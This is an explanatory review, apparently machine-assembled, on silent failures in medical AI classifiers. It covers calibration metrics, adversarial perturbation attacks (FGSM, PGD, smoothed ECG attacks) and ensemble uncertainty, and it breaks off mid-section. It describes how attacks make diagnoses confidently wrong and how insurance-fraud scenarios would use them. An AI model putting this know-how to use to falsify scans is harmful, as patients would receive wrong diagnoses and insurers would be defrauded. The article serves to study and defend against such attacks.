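# Silent failure in AI-based medical diagnosis: can confidence-aware ensembles detect adversarial inputs?

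## What is a silent failure, and how does it differ from poor calibration?

Diagnostic AI systems take a scan, photograph or recorded signal from a patient and return a label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a mole. Most are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers tune on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. The systems also give each label a confidence score, which a hospital can use to decide which cases a clinician should read as well. A silent failure is a wrong label with a high score. Because the score is high, the error isn't flagged, and it enters the patient's record looking like any correct result.

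Some silent failures are accidental, as when a clinic buys a new scanner or a tumour happens to look like a harmless lump. Others are caused by an attacker who changes a scan too slightly for a clinician to notice, but enough to make the network err with high confidence. One proposed safeguard is to run several networks on the same case and send it to a human when their confidence is low or their answers differ.

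To judge that safeguard, we need to distinguish two properties of a confidence score that papers in the field often conflate. The first is calibration, which means that the score matches the true error rate on average. The second, which the safeguard depends on, is that the score is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A score can have either property without the other.

### One scan, from pixels to referral

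A neural network might classify a dermoscopy image, a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, as benign or malignant. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, such as 3.0 for benign and 0.0 for malignant. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Here *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*⁰ is 1, so benign receives 20.1/21.1, or about 0.95, and malignant about 0.05. The class with the larger value becomes the label, and that value is usually also the confidence score, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

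Softmax converts logits into proportions that sum to one without checking whether the answer is correct. It does this even for a lesion unlike anything in the training data.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, define the general rule using a classifier *m*, a confidence scoring function *g* and a threshold τ. For an input *x*, the system outputs *m*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≥ τ and otherwise withholds the answer. The system would label the lesion above "benign" with τ at 0.90 but send it to a dermatologist with τ at 0.97. Sending the case to a doctor is called referral, and the technical literature also calls it selective prediction or the reject option. The function *g* can be the softmax confidence, the spread among several networks' outputs, or the output of a separate network that developers train to predict errors.

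The idea is much older than deep learning. Chow derived the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, according to *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026). Leibig and colleagues ran an early medical test with neural networks on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Setting aside 20% or more of the images, starting with the least certain, notably raised accuracy on the rest, according to the summary in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022).

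Any such system has four possible outcomes for a case:

| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Label correct** | correct answer, delivered | unneeded referral |
| **Label wrong** | silent failure | error caught by referral |

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define silent failures as cases that defeat both the classifier and the confidence score. (Readers who go to the originals should watch the labels. Bungert and his co-authors file a silent failure under "false negative", a failure that the detector missed, while the earlier paper by Jaeger's group files the same event under "false positive", a wrong answer that the system accepted.)

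Whether a failure is silent depends on the confidence score and the threshold as well as on the network. Bungert and colleagues show an image from a clinical site outside the training data that a network misclassifies. The maximum softmax probability is low enough for a threshold to catch the error, but another confidence score for the same prediction is high, so the error passes. A hospital could eliminate silent failures by setting the threshold τ so high that every case goes to a clinician. A claim that a system catches errors therefore means little without the share of cases it refers.

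Catching an error also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

High confidence scores on wrong answers are common enough to worry about. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that answer questions about brain MRI scans, in which the mean stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. A threshold of 0.80 would accept a wrong answer of average confidence in every case. Bungert's group examined four biomedical tasks and found that no confidence score reliably prevented silent failures.

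### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The standard example from Guo and colleagues has 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8; if the model is calibrated, 80 of them should be right. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence. With Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

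Nobody can verify that condition exactly on a finite set of scans, because few scans share exactly the same score. Researchers therefore sort predictions into *M* bins by confidence, compare accuracy with mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

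Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a network classifies 100 scans. On 60 its confidence is 0.90 and it gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.70 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

In widely cited work, Guo's group found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident. On everyday photographs, a 110-layer network had a mean confidence well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for a 5-layer design from 1998. That finding is now partly out of date, because later architectures, including vision transformers, combine high accuracy with good calibration in work that *VOLTA* (2026) reviews. Developers can also correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, which takes little compute and divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. Poor calibration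 is therefore largely manageable, but silent failure involves more than poor calibration.

### Two models with opposite faults

Model A reads 1,000 scans, gives each a confidence of 0.95, and errs on 50. Its accuracy of 95% matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. With a threshold of 0.90, the system refers none of the 50 errors, so all of them are silent. With a threshold of 0.96, it refers all 1,000 scans. Because every scan has the same confidence, no threshold can separate the errors from the correct readings.

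Model B reads the same scans and also errs on 50. It gives each correct answer 0.60 and each wrong answer 0.55. The scans at 0.60 are right every time, a gap of 0.40, and those at 0.55 are never right, a gap of 0.55. The ECE comes to 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.55, about 0.41, which is dreadful. Yet a threshold of 0.58 refers exactly the 50 errors and nothing else. (The 0.41 assumes bins narrow enough to hold the two groups apart. With ten equal bins both groups fall into the one that ends at 0.60, and the ECE drops to 0.35, though the model is the same.)

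These two simplified models show which fault is easier to repair. Model B can be fixed by rescaling its two scores so that they are further apart but in the same order. No rescaling can fix Model A, because its 1,000 identical scores would still be identical afterwards. According to *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), no calibration method that preserves the order of a classifier's scores can improve how well they separate the classes. The same reasoning applies to how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Cases like Model A also come up in research on language models. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) points out that an error detector that returns the average error rate for every query is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which queries to hold back.

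People confuse the two properties because a calibrated score that also varies widely from case to case does help with referral. With such a score, 40 in 100 cases scored 0.60 are errors, compared with 1 in 100 scored 0.99. Model A's scores lack this variation. Calibration does not require it, although the medical literature sometimes defines calibration as if it did. Dawood, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Deep Learning Model Calibration Using Evidential Neural Networks And Uncertainty-Aware Training*, describe a well-calibrated model as less confident when wrong and more confident when right. Model B fits that description, but it would do very badly on the variant of the ECE they use to measure their networks.

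### Measuring whether a score finds the errors

A measure of failure detection must be based on how the scores rank cases. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank good cases as more suspicious than bad ones. When the task is finding a classifier's errors, the bad cases are its wrong answers, and lower confidence makes a case more suspicious. Medical papers also report an AUROC for the diagnosis itself, which measures how well the classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones and does not measure how well its confidence scores identify its errors.

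Failure AUROC has a blind spot, which Jaeger and colleagues stress: it ignores how many errors the classifier makes. A change in training that adds a batch of easily spotted errors makes the classifier worse and can raise the AUROC. They recommend a measure built from two quantities that matter in use. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Five scans, in order of confidence, are enough to draw the curve:

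| Confidence | Label | Coverage with the threshold here | Risk among answered scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 0.94 | wrong | 40% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.87 | right | 60% | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.71 | right | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.58 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |

Reading the table from the bottom up shows how referral changes the risk. Sending the least confident scan to a clinician cuts it from 40% to 25%. Sending more raises it again, because the remaining error has a confidence of 0.94 and correct answers are referred before it. The average of the five risks, 0.297, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. Joining the points with straight lines, as Jaeger's group does, gives 0.257, but with thousands of scans the two methods give nearly the same result. If both errors had been at the bottom of the list, the average would have been 0.13.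 The AUROC for the same five scans is 4/6, or 0.67, because the wrong answer has the lower confidence in four of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

Both measures correctly rank Model B above Model A. Model A has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AURC of 0.05, which equals its error rate. Model B has an AUROC of 1 and an AURC of about 0.001.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC puts too much weight on errors near the top of the ranking. In the table, the error at 0.94 contributes more than six times as much to the average as the error at 0.58. They propose dividing the silent failures at each threshold by all cases instead of by the answered ones. This lowers the ratio to four, and the resulting average can be read as the risk of an undetected failure for any incoming patient. The change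 altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. Extra weight on the most confident errors may not seem like much of a defect to someone worried about attacks, but it makes AURC hard to interpret as a risk to patients.

### What happens when researchers improve calibration

These measures make it possible to test the distinction experimentally. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with several methods known to improve calibration, then tested how well the resulting confidence found errors. One such method is label smoothing, which trains the network towards targets slightly short of full certainty. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs, it lowered the failure AUROC of a 110-layer network from 0.908 to 0.819 and more than doubled the AURC, from 0.010 to 0.025. Another method,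 focal loss, barely changed the AUROC. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these methods often bring average confidence down to average accuracy but also narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the extent of this problem and argues that, with proper techniques, calibration can help failure detection in certain tasks. The two positions are compatible, since calibrating a network may help or harm its ranking of errors, and the ECE alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

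Hospital data provide similar but weaker evidence. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained networks to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. The records-only network had the lowest ECE, 1.4 percentage points, but the worst results under referral. Its diagnostic AUROC was 0.681 when it answered every case and 0.625 when averaged over referral thresholds, so on average it performed worse on the cases it kept than on the full set. A network that used both records and X-rays, and gave rare conditions extra weight in training, had an ECE of 4.9 points and the best result under referral, 0.764. A hospital choosing by ECE would therefore have picked the network that performed worst under referral. The comparison does not isolate the effect of ECE, however, because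 the networks also differ in diagnostic skill and the results vary widely between conditions.

Lechuga López and colleagues find that calibration error within the rarer class, the patients who have the condition, does predict poor results under referral. For the combined network without extra weighting, this error averages 49 points, compared with an overall ECE of 2. But error computed only over sick patients rises whenever a network gives them low probabilities, and a network that cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones can do that while being perfectly calibrated overall. The within-class error probably measures discrimination as much as calibration, which would explain why it predicts poor referral results when the overall ECE does not.

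### When someone causes the failure on purpose

All of these figures come from scans that nobody had tampered with. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly to make the model err. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually per pixel or per signal sample. On an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, with a budget of 4/255, each pixel can change by at most four levels.

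Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which pixel changes raise the score of the wrong class. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and must learn from the model's answers or practise on a substitute model. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, including any detector and its threshold. A white-box attack isn't necessarily adaptive, because the attacker may have all the classifier's parameters but not account for the detector.

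The difference matters for confidence scores. Adaptive attacks can keep confidence high while the label stays wrong, whereas early detectors assumed that tampering lowers confidence (*AEGIS*, 2026). Even attackers who ignore the detector may defeat a plain softmax score. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that the softmax maximum distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.105 at a budget of 4/255, far below chance, because the attack had made the model very confident in the wrong class. A score measuring the prediction's stability under small changes reached 0.80. When the attack also targeted stability, that score's AUROC fell to 0.09, although pursuing both targets made the attack succeed less often.

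### Several designs under one name

"Confidence-aware ensemble" is a descriptive term, rather than a standard method's name, for any group of models that answers or refers a case depending on the members' confidence and agreement. The members may be separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or repeated runs of one network with random units switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). Kurz and colleagues reviewed 22 medical studies from 2016 to 2021 and found these two most often, along with combinations of both, a single network with several output layers, and repeated runs on altered copies of the same image.

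The rule for referral also varies. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares several designs for medical images. One trains copies of the same network from different random starting points and uses the variation among their outputs to decide when to defer. Another passes the ensemble's outputs and two measures of uncertainty to a small second network, which picks a diagnosis or defers. An attacker would have to fool a different mechanism in each design, so one design's success in detecting attacks is weak evidence that another would detect them.

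*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports detection rates of up to 100% for attacked radiology images, with a threshold chosen by hand for the particular model and low-confidence images discarded. The value of this result depends on how many untampered scans the same rule discards and on what the attacker knew. For ensembles, the question is whether altering a scan to force a wrong diagnosis lowers the members' confidence, or makes their answers diverge, enough to send the scan to a clinician, even when the attacker has prepared for this check.

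## How does a barely visible change produce a confident wrong diagnosis?

An attacker who stays within a small perturbation budget can't change any single pixel by much. But a scan has tens of thousands of pixels, and the attacker can change them all at once so that every change pushes the model's output the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the sum of these small pushes is the main reason adversarial inputs work. The argument is easiest to follow in a model that only multiplies and adds.

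### The arithmetic of many small changes

Suppose a linear model classifies a greyscale image of a mole, 224 pixels by 224, as benign or malignant. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The model multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b, \qquad P(\text{malignant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

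The second formula is softmax for two classes, where *z* is the malignant logit minus the benign logit. The label is "malignant" if *z* is positive and "benign" if it is negative.

Say that a harmless mole gets a *z* of −2. The probability of malignancy is then 12%, so the model answers "benign" with 88% confidence. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness levels. To raise *z* as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. With an average weight size *m* of 0.005, each pixel contributes only 0.0001 on average. But there are 50,176 pixels:

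$$\Delta z = \epsilon\, m\, n = 0.02 \times 0.005 \times 50{,}176 \approx 5.0$$

The logit moves from −2 to about +3, and the probability of malignancy rises from 12% to 95%.

Goodfellow et al. point out that the shift can grow with the number of pixels *n* while the change to each pixel stays the same. This assumes that *m* doesn't shrink as images get larger. If it shrank in proportion, a larger image would be no easier to attack.

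Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a faulty sensor raises or lowers each pixel by 0.02 at random, about half of the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0001 × √50,176, or 0.0224. The attacker's shift is 224 times that standard deviation. Typical noise leaves the probability of malignancy between 11.7% and 12.2%, and noise would have to shift the logit by 89 standard deviations to change the label.

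### Finding the worst direction in a neural network

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel. A white-box attacker uses the gradient instead, which lists how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Developers already compute gradients during training, when they adjust the parameters to reduce the loss *L*, a number that is high when the network gives the true label *y* a low probability. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, does this in one step:

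$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. For the linear model, the formula gives exactly the brightening and darkening rule.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

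$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

If a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, a pixel that moves in the same direction at each step reaches its limit after four steps.

An attack based on straight lines works on deep networks, even though they are considered highly nonlinear, because developers build them largely from linear pieces, which are easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily increased ε for one image of a handwritten digit, the network's logits followed nearly straight segments.

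They also tested the one-step attack on a whole set of handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25 that leaves the digits readable. A deep network built from linear pieces got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with a mean confidence of 97.6% on its errors. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error rate to 86.2%. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%, but mean confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%. The success of such a crude attack supports the linear explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

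### Why confidence rises with the error

The mole example also shows how the confidence score changes as the attacker uses more of the budget. The last column assumes a system that refers any case with confidence below 0.85.

| Change per pixel | Logit | Label | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | benign | 88% | accepted |
| 0.005 | −0.7 | benign | 68% | referred |
| 0.01 | +0.5 | malignant | 62% | referred |
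| 0.02 | +3.0 | malignant | 95% | accepted |
| 0.04 | +8.0 | malignant | over 99.9% | accepted |

Confidence falls as the image approaches the boundary between the classes and rises again on the other side. The referral rule therefore catches an attacker who stops just past the boundary, but one who keeps altering the image gets a wrong label with more confidence than the correct label had before the attack.

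Softmax can assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis because its output depends only on the gaps between logits, even for images unlike the training data. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random static. The network assigned some digit a probability above one half on 98% of them, with a mean confidence of 92.8%.

A ReLU network can be confident and wrong for a geometric reason. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions and behaves as a linear model within each. An input moving in a straight line away from the training data eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%, unless the leading rates are equal. In 2019, Hein and colleagues published a general result on the confidence of ReLU networks far from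 their training data.

An adversarial scan, by contrast, is very close to a real one, so distance from the data can't explain its high score. Both cases occur because a linear response keeps growing in whatever direction the input moves.

Other designs can become less confident when attacked. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, a unit responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point. When Goodfellow's group attacked a shallow RBF network, it misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its mean confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A referral rule would have caught nearly all of these errors. But RBF units generalise poorly, and the group could not train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant to attack.

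### Useful patterns that are easy to alter

The linear explanation doesn't account for why training gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that a network uses any signal that helps it predict the labels in its training data, including "non-robust features", which are useful for prediction but easy to change with a small perturbation (summarised in Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*).

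Suppose the malignant moles in a training set have a slightly different fine texture, too faint for a dermatologist to notice. A network that uses this texture will be more accurate on ordinary images. An attacker can then add the "malignant" texture to a benign mole without altering its visible shape or colour. We should expect the network to classify the altered image as malignant with high confidence, because the image contains a pattern that went with malignancy throughout training. This is compatible with the linear explanation of how small changes add up, and it describes what those changes may be altering.

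Making a network ignore fragile patterns could reduce its accuracy on ordinary patients. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites work that found this trade-off and describes it as an ethical problem for medicine, because protecting against a possible attacker may mean more wrong diagnoses for everyone else.

### Attacks on retinal, chest and skin images

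Finlayson's group tested three classifiers similar to those that had recently matched specialists in published studies. The classifiers detected diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in dermoscopy images. All three used ResNet-50, a standard network that the researchers adapted to each task. The researchers attacked them using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02. For the black-box version, they made the altered images on a separately trained copy of the network and then gave them to the target, because such images often fool other models too.

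| Accuracy / mean confidence | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 91.0% / 90.4% | 94.9% / 96.1% | 87.6% / 94.1% |
| White-box PGD | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% / 90.9% | 15.1% / 92.6% | 37.9% / 92.0% |

In the white-box attack, every diagnosis was wrong and the mean confidence rounded to 100%, higher than on untampered images. A confidence threshold high enough to refer these cases would also refer many ordinary ones. The black-box attack was less successful, especially on skin images, but average confidence was again of little use for detecting it. On the retinal images, average confidence was slightly higher than before the attack.

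The evidence that nobody would notice the changes is weaker, because the researchers relied on their own judgment of the images and reported no test with clinicians. The substitute model in the black-box attack also had the same architecture as the target, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

Later work questioned how far such results generalise. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 studies and found that each used a single chest X-ray dataset and nine tested a single architecture. In their own evaluation, which covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, robustness varied widely and some models resisted the attacks. They also consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have access to a particular hospital's model and data, which makes the zeros in the table a worst case. However, medical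 images may need smaller changes than everyday photographs to fool a model, according to a finding by Ma and colleagues cited in *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

### Who would want a wrong diagnosis?

The most likely attacker may be someone who already handles the images and whose pay depends on the result. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for a mole's removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest clinic might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each image belongs to the right patient, the clinic can instead add an imperceptible perturbation to the genuine photograph. In one image from the article, the perturbation changes the classifier's output from over 99% confidence in "benign" to 100% confidence in "malignant".

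The earlier paper by Finlayson's group explains why the perturbation would be useful to a fraudster. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a patient almost as a fingerprint does, so an insurer could detect a substituted image, but a perturbation leaves the identifying details in place. A fraudulent clinic could also choose borderline moles, on which experts disagree, so that even a human reviewer would have trouble proving fraud. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive reading could have the opposite incentive, to alter mildly positive retinal images to make them negative.

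These scenarios are hypothetical, but the kind of fraud they describe does happen. The paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

### Heart tracings

Attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, have to look plausible in a different way. Ordinary PGD gives the trace small square steps that no heart produces. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020) introduced an attack that avoids these steps.

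The attack smoothed the perturbation by replacing each point with a weighted average of its neighbours. It did this with five bell-shaped sets of weights, from 5 to 19 samples wide, and added the average of the five results to the ECG. Each optimisation step calculated how a change in the raw perturbation would affect the network after smoothing, so the attack didn't lose its effect when smoothing removed the abrupt jumps.

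The attack targeted a 13-layer network that was 88% accurate at classifying short ECG recordings from a single pair of electrodes as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. It changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. In one example, the network labeled a normal rhythm correctly with 99% confidence, then labeled the altered version atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence. In another, the alteration changed the network's label from atrial fibrillation to normal rhythm, again with 100% confidence. Missing atrial fibrillation could leave a patient untreated and at greater risk of stroke.

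Two specialists reviewed 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs and judged that both ECGs belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs. They also tried to tell the altered ECG from the original in 100 pairs, and succeeded 62% of the time with the smooth attack and 95% with ordinary PGD. Guessing would give about 50%, so the smooth changes weren't quite invisible, but a clinician in practice wouldn't have the original for comparison. In another study, *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave 36 altered ECGs the same labels as the originals.

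Han and colleagues suggest that people are harder to fool because they use coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats, which small perturbations hardly affect. They also found that 87.6% of the altered ECGs were still misclassified after random noise was added and the result was smoothed, so successful attacks aren't isolated accidents. This fits the linear explanation, in which the direction of the change matters far more than its exact values. It also means that a little sensor noise is unlikely to undo the attack.

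### Worst-case changes and ordinary corruption

Hospitals encounter blurred and badly lit images every day, and some researchers argue that these matter more than deliberate attacks. A model has worst-case robustness on an image if no change within the budget makes it err. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, prefer to measure the probability that a randomly drawn change δ leaves the label correct:

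$$R(x,\gamma) = P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

Here γ is the maximum size of the change, and the tester chooses how to draw δ. The two measures can differ widely. The linear mole classifier has a probabilistic robustness of almost exactly 1 against random noise of 0.02 per pixel, but an attacker can change its label by altering each pixel by only 0.008.

Zhang's group tested two standard networks on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes from the MedMNIST v2 collection. The smaller network, ResNet-18, labelled 90.7% of the clean test images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66% under defocus and 40% under motion blur, compared with 72% and 41% for the larger ResNet-50. These results are compatible with the calculation for random noise, because blur changes neighbouring pixels together and often by much more than 0.02.

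ECG networks vary in a similar way. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021), slow drift in the signal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.04. Movement of the patient or the electrodes lowered it by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. (The networks and the measure differ from those of Han's group, so the figures can't be set directly against the 74%.)

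Zhang et al. consider the worst case less representative of real medical use. That is reasonable for a hospital worried about a shaky camera, but not for an insurer whose clients profit from a particular answer. Random sampling would almost never produce the perturbation that a fraudster calculates, so a high probabilistic score does not protect against fraud. The study included no adversarial attacks and reported no confidence scores, so it does not show whether the networks most robust to blur would also resist an attacker, or how many of the errors under blur were silent.

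### Has anyone attacked a clinical system this way?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no verified public case of anyone using an adversarial perturbation against a diagnostic system in clinical use. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of none in health care in 2019. AI Security Wire's later *Incident Report* describes manipulated chest X-rays at an unnamed NHS trust in the East of England, with misclassifications over about six weeks and confirmation in May 2026. General web and news searches found no corroboration, and an anonymous account of an unnamed hospital isn't enough to establish that the attack happened.

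Criminals attack hospital imaging departments by other means. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that cyberattacks on health care have reached unprecedented levels and that radiology is especially vulnerable. Victims notice ransomware because it blocks access to data, whereas an altered scan is meant to go unnoticed. Fabricated images are another danger. According to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* (2026), only 41% of radiologists who didn't know the study's purpose spontaneously identified AI-generated X-rays. The researchers warned that hackers could insert such images into hospital records, but they reported no case of it.

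Getting access to the data is an obstacle to the attacks in this section. A PGD attack requires access to the digital image before the model processes it, and Han's group acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to repeat their attack on data from a device such as a smartphone, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). A clinic that submits its own images to an insurer already has access to them.

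The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it would be for ransomware, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary diagnosis. Finlayson and his co-authors proposed that imaging devices store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each image at capture, so that investigators could later check whether anyone had changed it. Without a hash, a hospital that suspected tampering might have no original to compare with the scan.

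## How does an ensemble measure its own doubt, and does that catch ordinary errors?

An ensemble's referral rule uses a number for each scan that should be high when the ensemble is likely to be wrong. A single network provides little beyond its softmax output for calculating that number. An ensemble produces several softmax outputs for the same scan, so developers can use their average, the differences between them, or both. Some errors show up in only one of these measures, and some show up in neither.

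### Several answers for one scan

The most direct method is to train several networks for the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple alternative to the Bayesian methods that dominated research on uncertainty. Other researchers had already used ensembles to raise accuracy, but the three knew of no earlier study of how well ensembles measure uncertainty.

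Each network starts from different random parameters, so it also ends training with different ones. On scans like those in the training data, the networks tend to give similar answers because they were all trained to match the same labels. Training didn't force them to agree on unfamiliar scans, so their answers there may spread out. The original proposal also included training on adversarial examples to make the outputs smoother.

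Training five large networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids this by using a single network. Developers often switch off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them, and they normally stop when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching off random units while the network reads the same scan perhaps ten times, and they treat the ten outputs as the answers of ten ensemble members.

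Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a theoretical basis. A Bayesian model doesn't settle on one set of parameters θ. It weights every possible set by how plausible the training data *D* make it, and averages the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Kurz and colleagues explain that nobody can solve this integral exactly for a deep network. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both approximate it by averaging over a handful of parameter settings. The settings in a dropout run are all variants of one trained network, so they may differ less than the separately trained networks in a deep ensemble.

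Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network. The developer makes several altered copies, for example by flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image, and runs the same network on all of them. If the diagnosis depends on the angle of the image, the outputs will vary. Ayhan and Berens proposed the method for medical images, and four of the 22 studies that Kurz's group reviewed used it.

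### Entropy and disagreement

All of these methods produce a set of *M* predictions. Let *p*ₘ(*k*) be the probability that member *m* gives to class *k*. The ensemble's prediction is usually the plain average,

$$\bar{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k),$$

and the class with the highest average becomes the label. The entropy of that average measures how evenly it spreads the probability over the classes:

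$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{k} \bar{p}(k)\,\ln \bar{p}(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it is highest at 50:50, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The nat is the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

An average can be close to 50:50 because every member is undecided or because confident members contradict each other. To separate the two, researchers calculate each member's own entropy, average the results, and subtract this from the total:

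$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}} = \underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{entropy of the mean}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}$$

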